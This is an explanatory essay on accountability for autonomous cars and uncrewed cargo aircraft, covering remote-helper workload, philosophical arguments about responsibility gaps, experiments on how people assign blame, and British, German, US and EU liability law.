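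On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm. The company later said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but that requests spiked and some answers were late. Hundreds of cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

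On an ordinary day the helpers seem to have time to spare. In February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number on duty worldwide at about 70, for 3,000 cars driving more than four million miles a week. At one intervention every 200 miles, the rate later seen in California, each helper would have fewer than two an hour. (This leaves out routine requests, such as checking whether a car is clean.)

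A power cut can cause more requests for help than remote helpers can handle. Imagine 500 cars in the dark part of a city, each driving for two minutes between traffic lights that are out and asking for help at every one. If each answer takes a minute of a helper's time, 70 helpers can give 70 answers a minute, so each car gets one about every seven minutes and spends about five of those minutes stopped at a junction. Adding cars makes the wait longer, and doubling the number of helpers would still leave each car stopped for more than a minute and a half at every light.

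The better remedy is for the cars to need help less often. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That shifts some of the judgement back to the car, and the approver then has to test whether the car can handle it. A company can also run fewer vehicles, as Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its reply that it does when its helpers are too busy. An aircraft operator can stop launching more aircraft, but those already flying need a safe way to continue without an answer from a helper.

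### Smaller crews and larger fleets

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has studied two proposals for flying large airliners with fewer pilots, a more cautious step than removing them all. In one, two pilots are aboard, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In the other, a single pilot does the whole flight. EASA's research project reported in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could show that flying with one pilot resting was as safe as having two at the controls.

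Some of the reasons are ordinary. The lone pilot may fall asleep, be taken ill or need the toilet, and nobody else is there to catch a wrong setting. If something goes wrong, the resting pilot has to wake up, get to the seat and understand the problem while still groggy, which is an unusually bad version of the takeover Bainbridge described.

These findings apply only partly to a freighter with nobody aboard. A remote pilot can have a colleague in the next chair to take over in case of illness, and can hand over control before taking a break. But a remote pilot working alone at night can still fall asleep, and has nobody to check their work unless the operator pays for a second person. EASA was also judging cockpits designed for two people, so its conclusion doesn't rule out an aircraft designed from the start to fly without pilots aboard.

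Studies of one person supervising several aircraft also suggest that supervisors depend on good automation. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones on military missions while searching for targets and watching for system faults. Spoken alerts and an autopilot both reduced the interference between these tasks. The autopilot also helped the pilots find targets, presumably because it left them more time to look.

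In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested larger numbers by asking 42 US Navy personnel to look after 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight. The missiles flew themselves, so the job was closer to supervising a fleet than to piloting. With 16 missiles, people performed clearly worse and lost track of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance starts to suffer when someone is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. By that measure, the supervisor with 20 aircraft could comfortably handle calls of three minutes each but would be overloaded if they took five.

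The 70 per cent figure comes from a simulated mission in which there was always something to do. A supervisor of cargo aircraft may instead have hours of quiet and then several calls at once. An operator that wants one pilot to supervise 20 freighters should therefore test its supervisors on real shifts, including the last hours of the night, and give them an unexpected storm to handle when nothing has happened since midnight.

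## Whether a device can bear moral responsibility

At three in the morning, a line of thunderstorms builds across the route of an uncrewed cargo plane flying to Durango. Its remote pilot is busy with another aircraft. The route planner, a neural network, diverts the plane into a gap between two storms. The gap closes, turbulence breaks up the aircraft, and the wreckage kills a man asleep in his house.

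If a pilot aboard had carelessly picked that gap, the man's family could have blamed the pilot. Here a planner picked it, and perhaps nobody who built, ran or supervised the planner did anything wrong. The family may still get compensation, but whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question.

### Four conditions

Aristotle held that a person is responsible for an act only if they control it and know what they are doing. Many modern philosophers add that the person must be able to respond to reasons and to answer to others for the act.

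A current driving system has a good deal of control in the sense that it steers the car and would have steered differently if the road had been different. But it has no control over its aims, because its developers decide how much weight to give a collision relative to a delay, and the system can't conclude that they got this wrong.

The software may have an accurate estimate of where a child is and how fast she is moving. Searle and the functionalists disagree about whether that amounts to knowing that a child is there. A car with a language model can describe what a child's death would mean to her parents, but the description may have no effect on how the car steers.

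To judge whether an agent is sensitive to reasons, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether it would recognise good reasons to act differently, including moral ones, and act on at least some of them. A car that slows down near a school does something like this, and comparing its behaviour in paired scenes can show how far the ability extends. Fischer and Ravizza also require that people have come to see themselves as fair targets for other people's reactions. Present cars have nothing that corresponds to this.

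The last condition is the hardest for a machine to meet. A car can supply a log, and a language model can add an explanation and an apology. But answering to the dead man's family requires understanding their complaint, accepting or disputing it, and acting differently because of it. After a crash, engineers do that on the machine's behalf. Smith's objection that computers don't care about anything is strongest here.

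So a driving system partly meets the first three conditions and fails the fourth. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that partial success counts for nothing, because a system either can bear responsibility or cannot, and one that only optimises cannot. That seems too strict as a general rule, since children become responsible gradually. But we hold children partly responsible because they can already answer for some of what they do.

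### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In outline, his argument is:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and that requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict everything it will do.
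3. So they are not responsible for the actions they could not predict.
4. The machine is not a fit subject of blame either.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then falls into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. Matthias thinks society could give up such machines but won't, so it has to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

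The second step is weaker for the freighter than for the rover, because the rover kept learning after it left its makers. Developers generally stop a vehicle's network from learning before they release it, so the planner's developer could have tested the finished version in thousands of simulated storms. Nobody could have predicted this particular gap that night, but any pilot could have told the developer that gaps between thunderstorms close. Under American guidance, pilots should stay at least 20 miles from a severe storm.

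The first step requires too much foresight. A man who drives home drunk can't predict whether he will hit anyone, or whom, but we still blame him. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the reply that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, he says, is no guarantee against errors. But a maker without such a guarantee is still at fault if they knew, or could have found out, that the risk was too high.

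The fourth step holds for present machines because they can't answer to anyone, so whether the conclusion follows depends on what investigators learn about the people.

| What investigators find | Fitting target of blame |
|---|---|
| Tests had shown the planner entering gaps that closed, and a manager released it anyway | The manager |
| Nobody had tested it near storms | The developer's staff who planned the tests |
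| The operator used an old weather feed to save money | Whoever made that choice |
| The remote pilot saw the diversion with ten minutes to spare and ignored it | The remote pilot |
| The remote pilot had five aircraft calling at once | Whoever set the workload |
| Everybody took reasonable care, and the planner made a mistake that no sensible test would have revealed | Perhaps nobody |

Only the last row describes a responsibility gap. Even then, if the storm would have caught a careful human pilot too, nobody would have been to blame with a pilot aboard either, so the machine did not cause the gap. The machine causes a gap only in accidents where a human pilot would have been at fault and the people behind the machine were not.

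Such accidents can happen, since networks fail in ways that people don't expect, but each one makes the next easier to foresee. By the twentieth time a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus, the company could foresee it, whether or not it could have foreseen the first.

### Accepting the risk, and accepting the blame

An operator that can expect about seven accidents a year from its 100 cargo aircraft can't claim to be surprised when one crashes, even though it doesn't know in advance where the crash will happen.

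Knowingly accepting a risk isn't always wrong, and surgeons do it routinely. If the operator's risk was reasonable, nobody has reason to blame the operator for accepting it, but the operator still owes the family more than a stranger would. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he felt no worse about it than a bystander did. The operator is in a similar position, and owes the family an explanation and an effort to prevent another crash.

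Another reply is that somebody can accept responsibility in advance. Writing about military robots in 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a person of high enough rank could volunteer to take the blame for whatever a robot did. An airline executive could do the same for a fleet of freighters. This would settle who must explain a crash and who must resign over it. It is much less clear that anyone can become guilty by volunteering, since a thief is still guilty of the theft even if a colleague offers to go to prison instead.

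Several people can also share responsibility. An engineer may have included too few night storms in the training data, a tester may have skipped a case, and a dispatcher may have trusted an old forecast. Each is partly to blame, but the blame for three small mistakes may not add up to what a death seems to call for.

Organisations had this problem long before they had machines that learn. Suppose three managers vote separately on whether the weather is safe and whether the software is safe, and the flight leaves if a majority votes yes on each question.

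| | Weather safe? | Software safe? | Would launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three managers vote honestly on a flight, and it leaves although two of them think it unsafe. The company then seems more responsible for the launch than any of them. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that if a procedure for such group decisions leaves no responsibility gap and doesn't fragment responsibility among the members, it must let one person decide. Aviation does roughly this by naming a pilot in command.

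This shows that the gap isn't unique to machines, but it doesn't show that the gap is harmless. Investigators can at least ask the managers why they voted as they did, whereas nobody can get a reliable explanation of its decisions from the planner.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for keeping a machine under what they call meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the machine can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour.

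Neither condition requires a person to be operating the controls. An engineer who set the planner's limits months earlier might satisfy the tracing condition, while a remote pilot who can press a "divert" button but doesn't know how the planner treats storms does not.

In the storm, tracking would fail if the planner took account of the delivery time but not of the people living under the gap. Its designers presumably cared about those people, but their concern had no effect on the route. The approach is demanding, and it doesn't settle how many reasons a machine has to track before the control counts as meaningful. An approver can still use it to check, before anybody is hurt, which reasons should change the route, whether they do change it in tests, and who understands the planner well enough to answer for it.

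*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes three responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, there is nobody to blame for the harm. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain the decision. In an active responsibility gap, no human is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. An approver can do most about the active responsibility gap, by finding out who is supposed to notice that a storm is approaching and whether that person has time to act.

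### Choosing within the makers' limits

The philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby think that some responsibility can pass to the machine. They take their model from medieval theologians, who wondered how people designed by an all-knowing God could be responsible for their acts. The theologians answered that people use their intellect to work out which actions are reasonable and their will to select one. On a wet day, for example, you use your intellect to decide to take an umbrella and your will to pick the red one.

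In The Conversation's *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, Danks and Kirby apply medieval ideas about intellect and will to a driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Developers supply something like the taxi's intellect when they choose how it learns and how it can respond. If they specified exactly how it should behave at crosswalks, they are responsible for the collision. If the taxi met an oddly painted crosswalk and did something they hadn't specified, it acted mainly from its "will", so the taxi is responsible.

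Danks and Kirby are right that the amount of detail in a developer's instructions matters. An engineer who wrote "fly through gaps wider than ten miles" contributed more directly to the man's death than one who trained a network on a million flights. But the second engineer may be just as blameworthy, because that engineer chose to leave the decision to the network. On Danks and Kirby's account, developers could reduce their share of responsibility by specifying less, which gives aircraft developers a bad incentive.

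An unexpected output is also weak evidence of a will, since even a worn brake can surprise its maker. Danks and Kirby themselves say that a moral agent needs abilities such as shaping its own values, and that driverless taxis almost certainly lack them. It is then hard to see how a taxi can be responsible in the sense that makes blame appropriate. They also say they disagree with each other about what should follow if a taxi is responsible.

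### Blaming the nearest human

The legal philosopher John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people who have suffered harm usually want somebody punished. A robot is not a suitable target for punishment, and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap. One danger is that people will punish whoever is available.

When an automated system fails, the human nearest to it tends to take the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, and much less on how automation had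 left them with little practice at handling such a situation. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

Danks sees the same thing happening in medicine. In the University of Virginia's *Q&A*, he describes radiologists who have to sign off on an AI system's diagnoses without time to check them. This solves the problem of accountability "only by making humans the perpetual scapegoats". A remote pilot in charge of 20 freighters could end up in the same position.

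Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the nearest human. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of reports of AI harms, found that when Teslas on Autopilot ran into parked emergency vehicles, journalists blamed Tesla and asked why it was allowed to sell an unfinished product.

### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. In five studies, 4,913 Americans read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to step in after a mistake, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100 and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

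When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian, people blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, people blamed the human more than the machine.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Also included cars with two humans or two machines | 17 points |
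| 2 | 779 online workers | Also included cars with a single driver | 17 points |
| 3 | 973 online workers | The car had to hit one person or five | 4 points |
| 4 | 375 online workers | The story looked like a news article | 11 points |
| 5 | 2,000 people matched to the US population | The same article | 3 points |

A human's presence seems to have led participants to blame the machine less. In the second study, they rated its blame at 76 when it drove alone and at 59 when a human was supposed to be watching it, although it made the same mistake both times.

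Awad and Levine fear that juries will go too easy on carmakers, and think federal rules may have to make up for it. The final study gives this fear only weak support. It had the most representative sample, and participants blamed the human more, but by less than 3 points on a 100-point scale. They also read about an invented crash, with no lawyer arguing for either side.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence for Elish's idea. The researchers asked 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time and then suddenly requires its driver to take over. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they didn't blame the driver less. They rated the driver's responsibility about 55 to 65 points above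 that of the car or its manufacturer. It made no clear difference whether the driver had been reading the news or daydreaming.

The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, by contrast, reports an experiment in which people put more of the blame on the automated system and its maker than on the driver.

When nobody is driving, people shift blame away from the car's user. Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020), in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, found that 396 participants put little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars and a lot on manufacturers and the government. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared a machine and a human who each drove alone and made identical mistakes. Across two studies with 515 people, participants blamed the machine slightly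 more, even though they thought it more likely to make a mistake.

In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments in which 2,668 people judged cases where a vehicle injured a pedestrian. Participants held a robotaxi passenger more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. They didn't think the robotaxi passenger had more control, but they did expect that passenger to have foreseen what could go wrong.

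These experiments give an approver a fair idea of whom people will blame, but they don't show who deserves it. In the storm, the remote pilot is the one identifiable person who was supposed to be watching, so the public will probably blame the pilot first, even if five aircraft needed attention at once. An operator should therefore record each supervisor's workload and the warnings they received, so that investigators can see what the pilot could have done.

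### Legal personhood and punishment

Some people would deal with the gap by making the machine a legal person, as companies already are. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic person" status for the most advanced robots, an idea that many AI researchers and lawyers opposed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that when an AI agent can cause serious harm, it will be useful to have ways to hold the agent, or someone tied to it such as its owner, accountable. Danks suggests a limited form of personhood, so that a system could carry insurance or own property that a court could seize.

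Legal personhood doesn't require a mind. A court can make a company pay damages even though the company has no feelings. But a company has directors who can understand an accusation and change what the company does, while an autonomous freighter treated as a legal person would have only its insurance policy. Suppose the freighter has $5 million of cover and causes $20 million of damage in a crash. The victims would lose $15 million unless they could also claim from the operator or developer. Requiring the operator to carry the insurance would provide the same money without giving the operator a way to limit its losses.

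Ruling that a machine can't be legally at fault also has a drawback, because jurors may shift its share of the blame to people, including the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 mock jurors stories of harm involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that a system can't legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the blame again. In between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the person using the system. The stories were not about vehicles, but a jury could similarly shift blame to a pedestrian who crossed outside a crosswalk.

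Punishing the freighter itself would achieve very little, although fines work on the people who have to pay them. A regulator can ground the freighter to prevent another crash, and engineers can retrain its planner, without blaming either. A court could try to deter planners by threatening to scrap them, and an engineer could even write that threat into the planner's penalties, but raising the penalty for flying near storms would be simpler.

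That leaves retribution, which makes sense only if the machine can suffer or understand that it did wrong. We have little reason to think a route planner can do either. If one could, its owners would also have to consider whether they were treating it ethically, for example by making it carry parcels for 20 hours a day.

### What can pass to the machine

On all of these views, people can delegate the task of choosing a route round a storm to a machine, but the views differ about what responsibility those people keep.

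If Matthias is right, no one bears some of the blame that a pilot would have borne, and an approver has to decide whether the benefits of the flights justify that. His critics hold that the operator still makes the decision to launch and can be at fault for launching too soon or testing too little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people have to supply the reasons the planner responds to, and that at least one of those people has to understand how well it does so. Legal personhood could transfer a duty to pay, but not guilt, to an insured machine.

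Danks and Kirby would let the most responsibility pass to the vehicle, since they think the taxi itself can sometimes be morally responsible. Even then, the taxi can't give the family an explanation they could question, or decide to change how the company tests its software. Before the first flight, an approver can ask the operator who will do those things after a crash and whether that person has the power to ground the fleet.

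## Who answers in law when nobody is driving or flying

Most traffic and aviation law puts duties on a driver or pilot. When there isn't one, legislators have to assign each duty to someone else.

### Where the duties go

Many of these duties have little to do with steering. A British driver must keep the tyres legal, make sure children wear seat belts, stop after a collision and carry insurance. The commander of a commercial flight is responsible for how the cargo is loaded, can refuse to carry a drunk passenger and must report a serious bird strike.

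Britain has an unusually detailed plan for reassigning these duties. In the table below, the taxi column follows the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, much of which is not yet in force. The aircraft columns combine existing law with the recommendations in the Law Commission's final report on aviation autonomy, published on 20 May 2026.

| Duty | Driverless taxi | Remotely piloted aircraft | Aircraft with nobody able to intervene |
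|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the rules of the road or air | Company responsible for the driving system | Remote pilot | Operator, by using an aircraft that can comply |
| Check the vehicle before it leaves | Licensed operator | Remote pilot, with help from ground staff | Operator |
| Look after passengers | Licensed operator | Remote pilot, with any cabin crew | Probably the operator |
| Report accidents | Both companies, under regulations still to come | Remote pilot | Probably the operator |
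| Pay for harm to bystanders | The vehicle's insurer first | The aircraft's owner or long-term lessee | The aircraft's owner or long-term lessee |

### Britain's three roles for cars

Every approved vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. The company will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to keep the vehicle driving safely and legally.

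If the car runs a red light, it commits a "traffic infraction", which means anything that would have been an offence or led to a penalty charge if a person had been in control. Officials imagine a human driver doing what the car did, but assume that nobody can prove what this driver was thinking, so offences that depend on intention don't count. The government can fine the company, or order it to make changes or to compensate other road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". That could cover people stuck behind a row of stalled taxis during a power cut.

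The user-in-charge is a person in the car who could take control but isn't driving, such as someone who reads while the car drives itself along a motorway. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, prosecutors can't charge the user-in-charge over the way the car drives. They can still charge a user-in-charge who is drunk, or who sets off in a car that any careful user would see was dangerous. Using an obviously dangerous car carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies.

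The protection ends a set time after the car prompts the user to take over, and regulations will have to make that time long enough. The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study needed 26 seconds, so a ten-second limit would make them legally responsible before they were ready. But the car must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if it fails to do so and an offence results, the user stays protected.

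None of this would have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Under British law, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to step in immediately, and her job was to do that. So test drivers will still be the easiest people to prosecute.

When a journey has no user-in-charge, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator has to detect problems and respond to them. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* lists keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns among the operator's tasks. Running a driverless car without a licensed operator will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

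One company might be both the self-driving entity and the operator, as Waymo presumably would be. If a carmaker is the self-driving entity and a taxi firm is the operator, each will have a reason to blame the other. The government can't fine the self-driving entity for an infraction "wholly caused" by an operator's breach of its licensing requirements. Suppose a helper had wrongly told a British robotaxi that a school bus's signals were off, as happened in Austin, and that the taxi firm had broken a rule on training. The carmaker would say that the helper caused the whole incident. The government could reply that the car drove past children because the carmaker had designed it to rely on a single answer. The word "wholly" makes it hard for a carmaker to avoid a fine just because the operator also did something wrong.

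### Punishing companies that hide what they know

British ministers describe the Act's rules on safety information as a duty of candour. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information that the law requires. Information counts as safety information if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

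For example, a developer's tests might show that its cars sometimes fail to stop for a child who runs out from behind a bus. If the developer omits those results from a report that must include them, and a car later kills a child in that way, the longer sentence applies. It doesn't apply if nobody at the company knew about the problem.

Companies can't go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. Regulations may require a company to nominate a person responsible for its safety information, and that person is guilty of the company's offence unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. The nominee could become another scapegoat if they have no power to see the test results. A senior manager is guilty only if they consented to or connived in the offence.

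These rules deal with dishonesty much better than with ignorance. A developer that never tests its cars near buses has no bad results to hide. Regulators therefore have to specify which tests they want, or companies will be legally safer if they test less.

### When the British rules take effect

Parliament still has to approve the safety principles before ministers can authorise any vehicle. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, published in October, the remaining consultation on the wider rules is due around the turn of the year. The Department for Transport aims to have the secondary legislation by the second half of 2027, which is when CMS expects the full system to start.

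Much of the legal detail is unsettled. The Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* asked for views on operator licensing, insurance, sanctions and the investigation of incidents. According to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), insurers want access to vehicle data because they can't settle a claim until they know whether the person or the system was driving.

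Companies can apply earlier for permits to run pilot taxi and bus services. Applications opened on 22 May 2026, and a service also needs the consent of the local transport authority, according to the Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). London's first robotaxi service, from Uber and the British developer Wayve, instead runs under ordinary private hire licences, so the law requires a human aboard, as Popa (2026) explained in September in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

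### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021, Germany passed a law for vehicles without drivers. It gives many of the duties to the vehicle's keeper, who must maintain it, and creates the role of technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, but must respond when it reports a problem and contact the passengers if it comes to an emergency stop.

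To pass a stopped bus, a German car would propose the manoeuvre, and the supervisor would approve or reject it. This is better than the exchange in Austin in one respect, because the supervisor knows they are deciding whether the car should go, not just whether some lights are flashing. That also makes the supervisor easier to blame. The keeper has to carry insurance that covers the supervisor, so a mistake shouldn't bankrupt an employee, but insurance doesn't protect anyone from prosecution.

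German law makes a vehicle's keeper pay for most harm the vehicle causes, so victims don't need to prove that the supervisor was careless. For automated driving, the law doubled the existing limits on compensation, to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. A victim who wants more has to show that somebody was at fault.

### Tickets and federal law in the United States

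In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The notice goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which barred Waymo from freeways in November. This is probably more useful than an ordinary ticket, because a fine of a few hundred dollars is too small to matter to Alphabet, while a series of notices about the same mistake could lead the department to withdraw part of Waymo's permit.

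Texas takes a simpler approach and treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law.

The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles and left drivers to the states. NHTSA sets standards for brakes and airbags and can order recalls, while states license drivers, write traffic rules and decide who pays after a crash. An automated driving system is part of the vehicle but also does the driver's job, so it spans both federal and state responsibilities. Congress has debated national legislation since 2017. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case and would restrict what states can regulate. Meeting a federal safety standard generally doesn't protect a manufacturer from lawsuits in state court.

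### Negligence and defective products

After an ordinary crash, an injured person usually claims that the driver was negligent. They have to show that the driver owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable driver, and caused the injury by doing so. A jury can decide this without technical help, because most jurors drive.

When a car driven by software injures someone, that person can claim that someone at the company was negligent, for example by skipping a test, or that the car was defective. In many product claims, the claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but does have to show that something was wrong with the product. If the fault is in the design, American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. When the design includes a neural network, both sides may need to hire experts and argue over training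 data to settle that question. If the experts cost $200,000 and the injury is worth $30,000, a sensible lawyer will turn the case down.

Claims over deaths are large enough to justify the expense of a lawsuit. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone and hit the car. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The driver was supposed to be watching the road, so the case shows that a company can't always put all the blame on the person at the controls.

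A new European Union directive will make product claims easier for products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a software developer can be liable even if another company built the car. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce, such as the one that Waymo's August 2025 release introduced in how its cars handled school buses.

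In most countries, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of neural networks will surely try this defence, though it should fail whenever a reasonable set of tests would have exposed the defect.

In 2023, the law professor William Widen and the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist Philip Koopman proposed instead that the law treat the software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human. If it drove worse than a reasonable person would have, its manufacturer would pay damages. After the collision with the girl in Santa Monica, a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable driver would have gone more slowly past a queue of parents' cars, and nobody would need to examine the code.

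A human driver with thirty clean years still pays for a crash they cause, so a company should pay for the few crashes a person would have avoided, even if it objects that its cars crash far less often than people do. A more serious difficulty is that the human standard can be too lenient. A reasonable driver might fail to see a pedestrian on a dark road, while a car with radar detects her more than five seconds before impact, as Uber's did in Tempe. The computer driver might then escape liability for a death it could easily have prevented. Victims would still need product liability claims for such cases, so the proposal works best as an addition to existing law.

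British victims will usually be able to avoid these arguments. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of an automated vehicle compensates them first, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. It handles enough claims to make hiring experts worthwhile.

### Who counts as an aircraft's pilot

The Law Commission recommends that British law keep its current distinction between remotely piloted and autonomous flight, under which anyone able to intervene counts as the remote pilot, even if they do so only in exceptional circumstances. On a commercial flight, the remote pilot would have the same responsibilities as the commander of an ordinary aircraft. Some companies wanted a new role of "flight supervisor" for a person who oversees a whole fleet, but the commission could not find a clear difference between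 that job and remote piloting.

This definition stops an operator from escaping a pilot's duties by changing the job title. It also means a supervisor with 20 freighters would be the legal pilot of all 20, including one they can't attend to because five others need attention. The number of aircraft per pilot therefore matters for fairness as well as safety.

The commission nevertheless rejects a fixed limit. More respondents to its consultation wanted a limit than didn't, but most of those who wanted one did not want a particular number in law. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* quotes the commission as saying that such a number "would risk being arbitrary" and could hold back innovation. The commission would let the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, set a limit for each operator.

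The way workload varies supports the commission. A pilot who can comfortably handle 20 aircraft when each call takes three minutes is overloaded when each takes five, so a legal maximum of 20 could be reasonable for one operator and dangerous for another. But case-by-case limits tend to rise gradually when companies are competing to cut staff, and outsiders can't object to a limit they don't know about. The CAA could publish each limit and the workload tests used to set it.

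An autonomous aircraft has no remote pilot. Under current rules for many drones, the operator must assign the missing pilot's duties to someone, including the duty to avoid collisions. The commission points out that it makes little sense to give this duty to a person who can't affect the flight. It recommends requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can itself stay within its authorised limits and airspace, follow the operator's procedures, avoid collisions, stop the flight if continuing is dangerous, and keep away from emergency operations unless it has permission.

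After a collision, the dispute would then be about whether the operator chose a capable aircraft. The wording needs more work, because it would require the operator to use an aircraft that can "avoid any risk of collision" with crewed aircraft, which no aircraft can do. The CAA would have to say how small the risk must be.

The commission thinks it is too early to make firm recommendations for large aircraft and those with passengers. It broadly favours giving the pilot's responsibilities to the operator, which could assign the practical work to ground staff or cabin crew. A flight supervisor who can't intervene might also take on jobs such as pre-flight checks and accident reports. It seems right that the operator should answer for the whole flight, since it chooses the aircraft, the route and the number of staff. The commission doesn't expect regulators to approve the more advanced uses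 of AI in aircraft for at least a decade.

An aircraft might also switch between remotely piloted and autonomous flight during one journey. If the government allows this, the commission wants the rules to specify who is responsible before, during and after each switch. Otherwise, after a crash, an operator could say the pilot was in charge, and the pilot could say control had already passed to the machine.

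### Delegated authority and the American drone rule

Lacher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about operators in their NASA study. They consider aircraft that use software to keep clear of each other, a job that pilots and air traffic controllers now do. An operator can give the software both the task and the authority to carry it out, but must still answer to the regulator for the result.

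Tracing accountability among several companies is harder. An outside company that supplies the software with traffic data, for example, answers to the operator under a contract, and perhaps also to the regulator if it needs official approval. Lacher and colleagues call this kind of accountability explicit, because a document sets it out and gives somebody the power to enforce it. Accountability is implicit when it rests on training, custom or what colleagues expect of each other. They think a developer will often have only implicit accountability to the operator for how its software performs, unless the regulator certifies the system.

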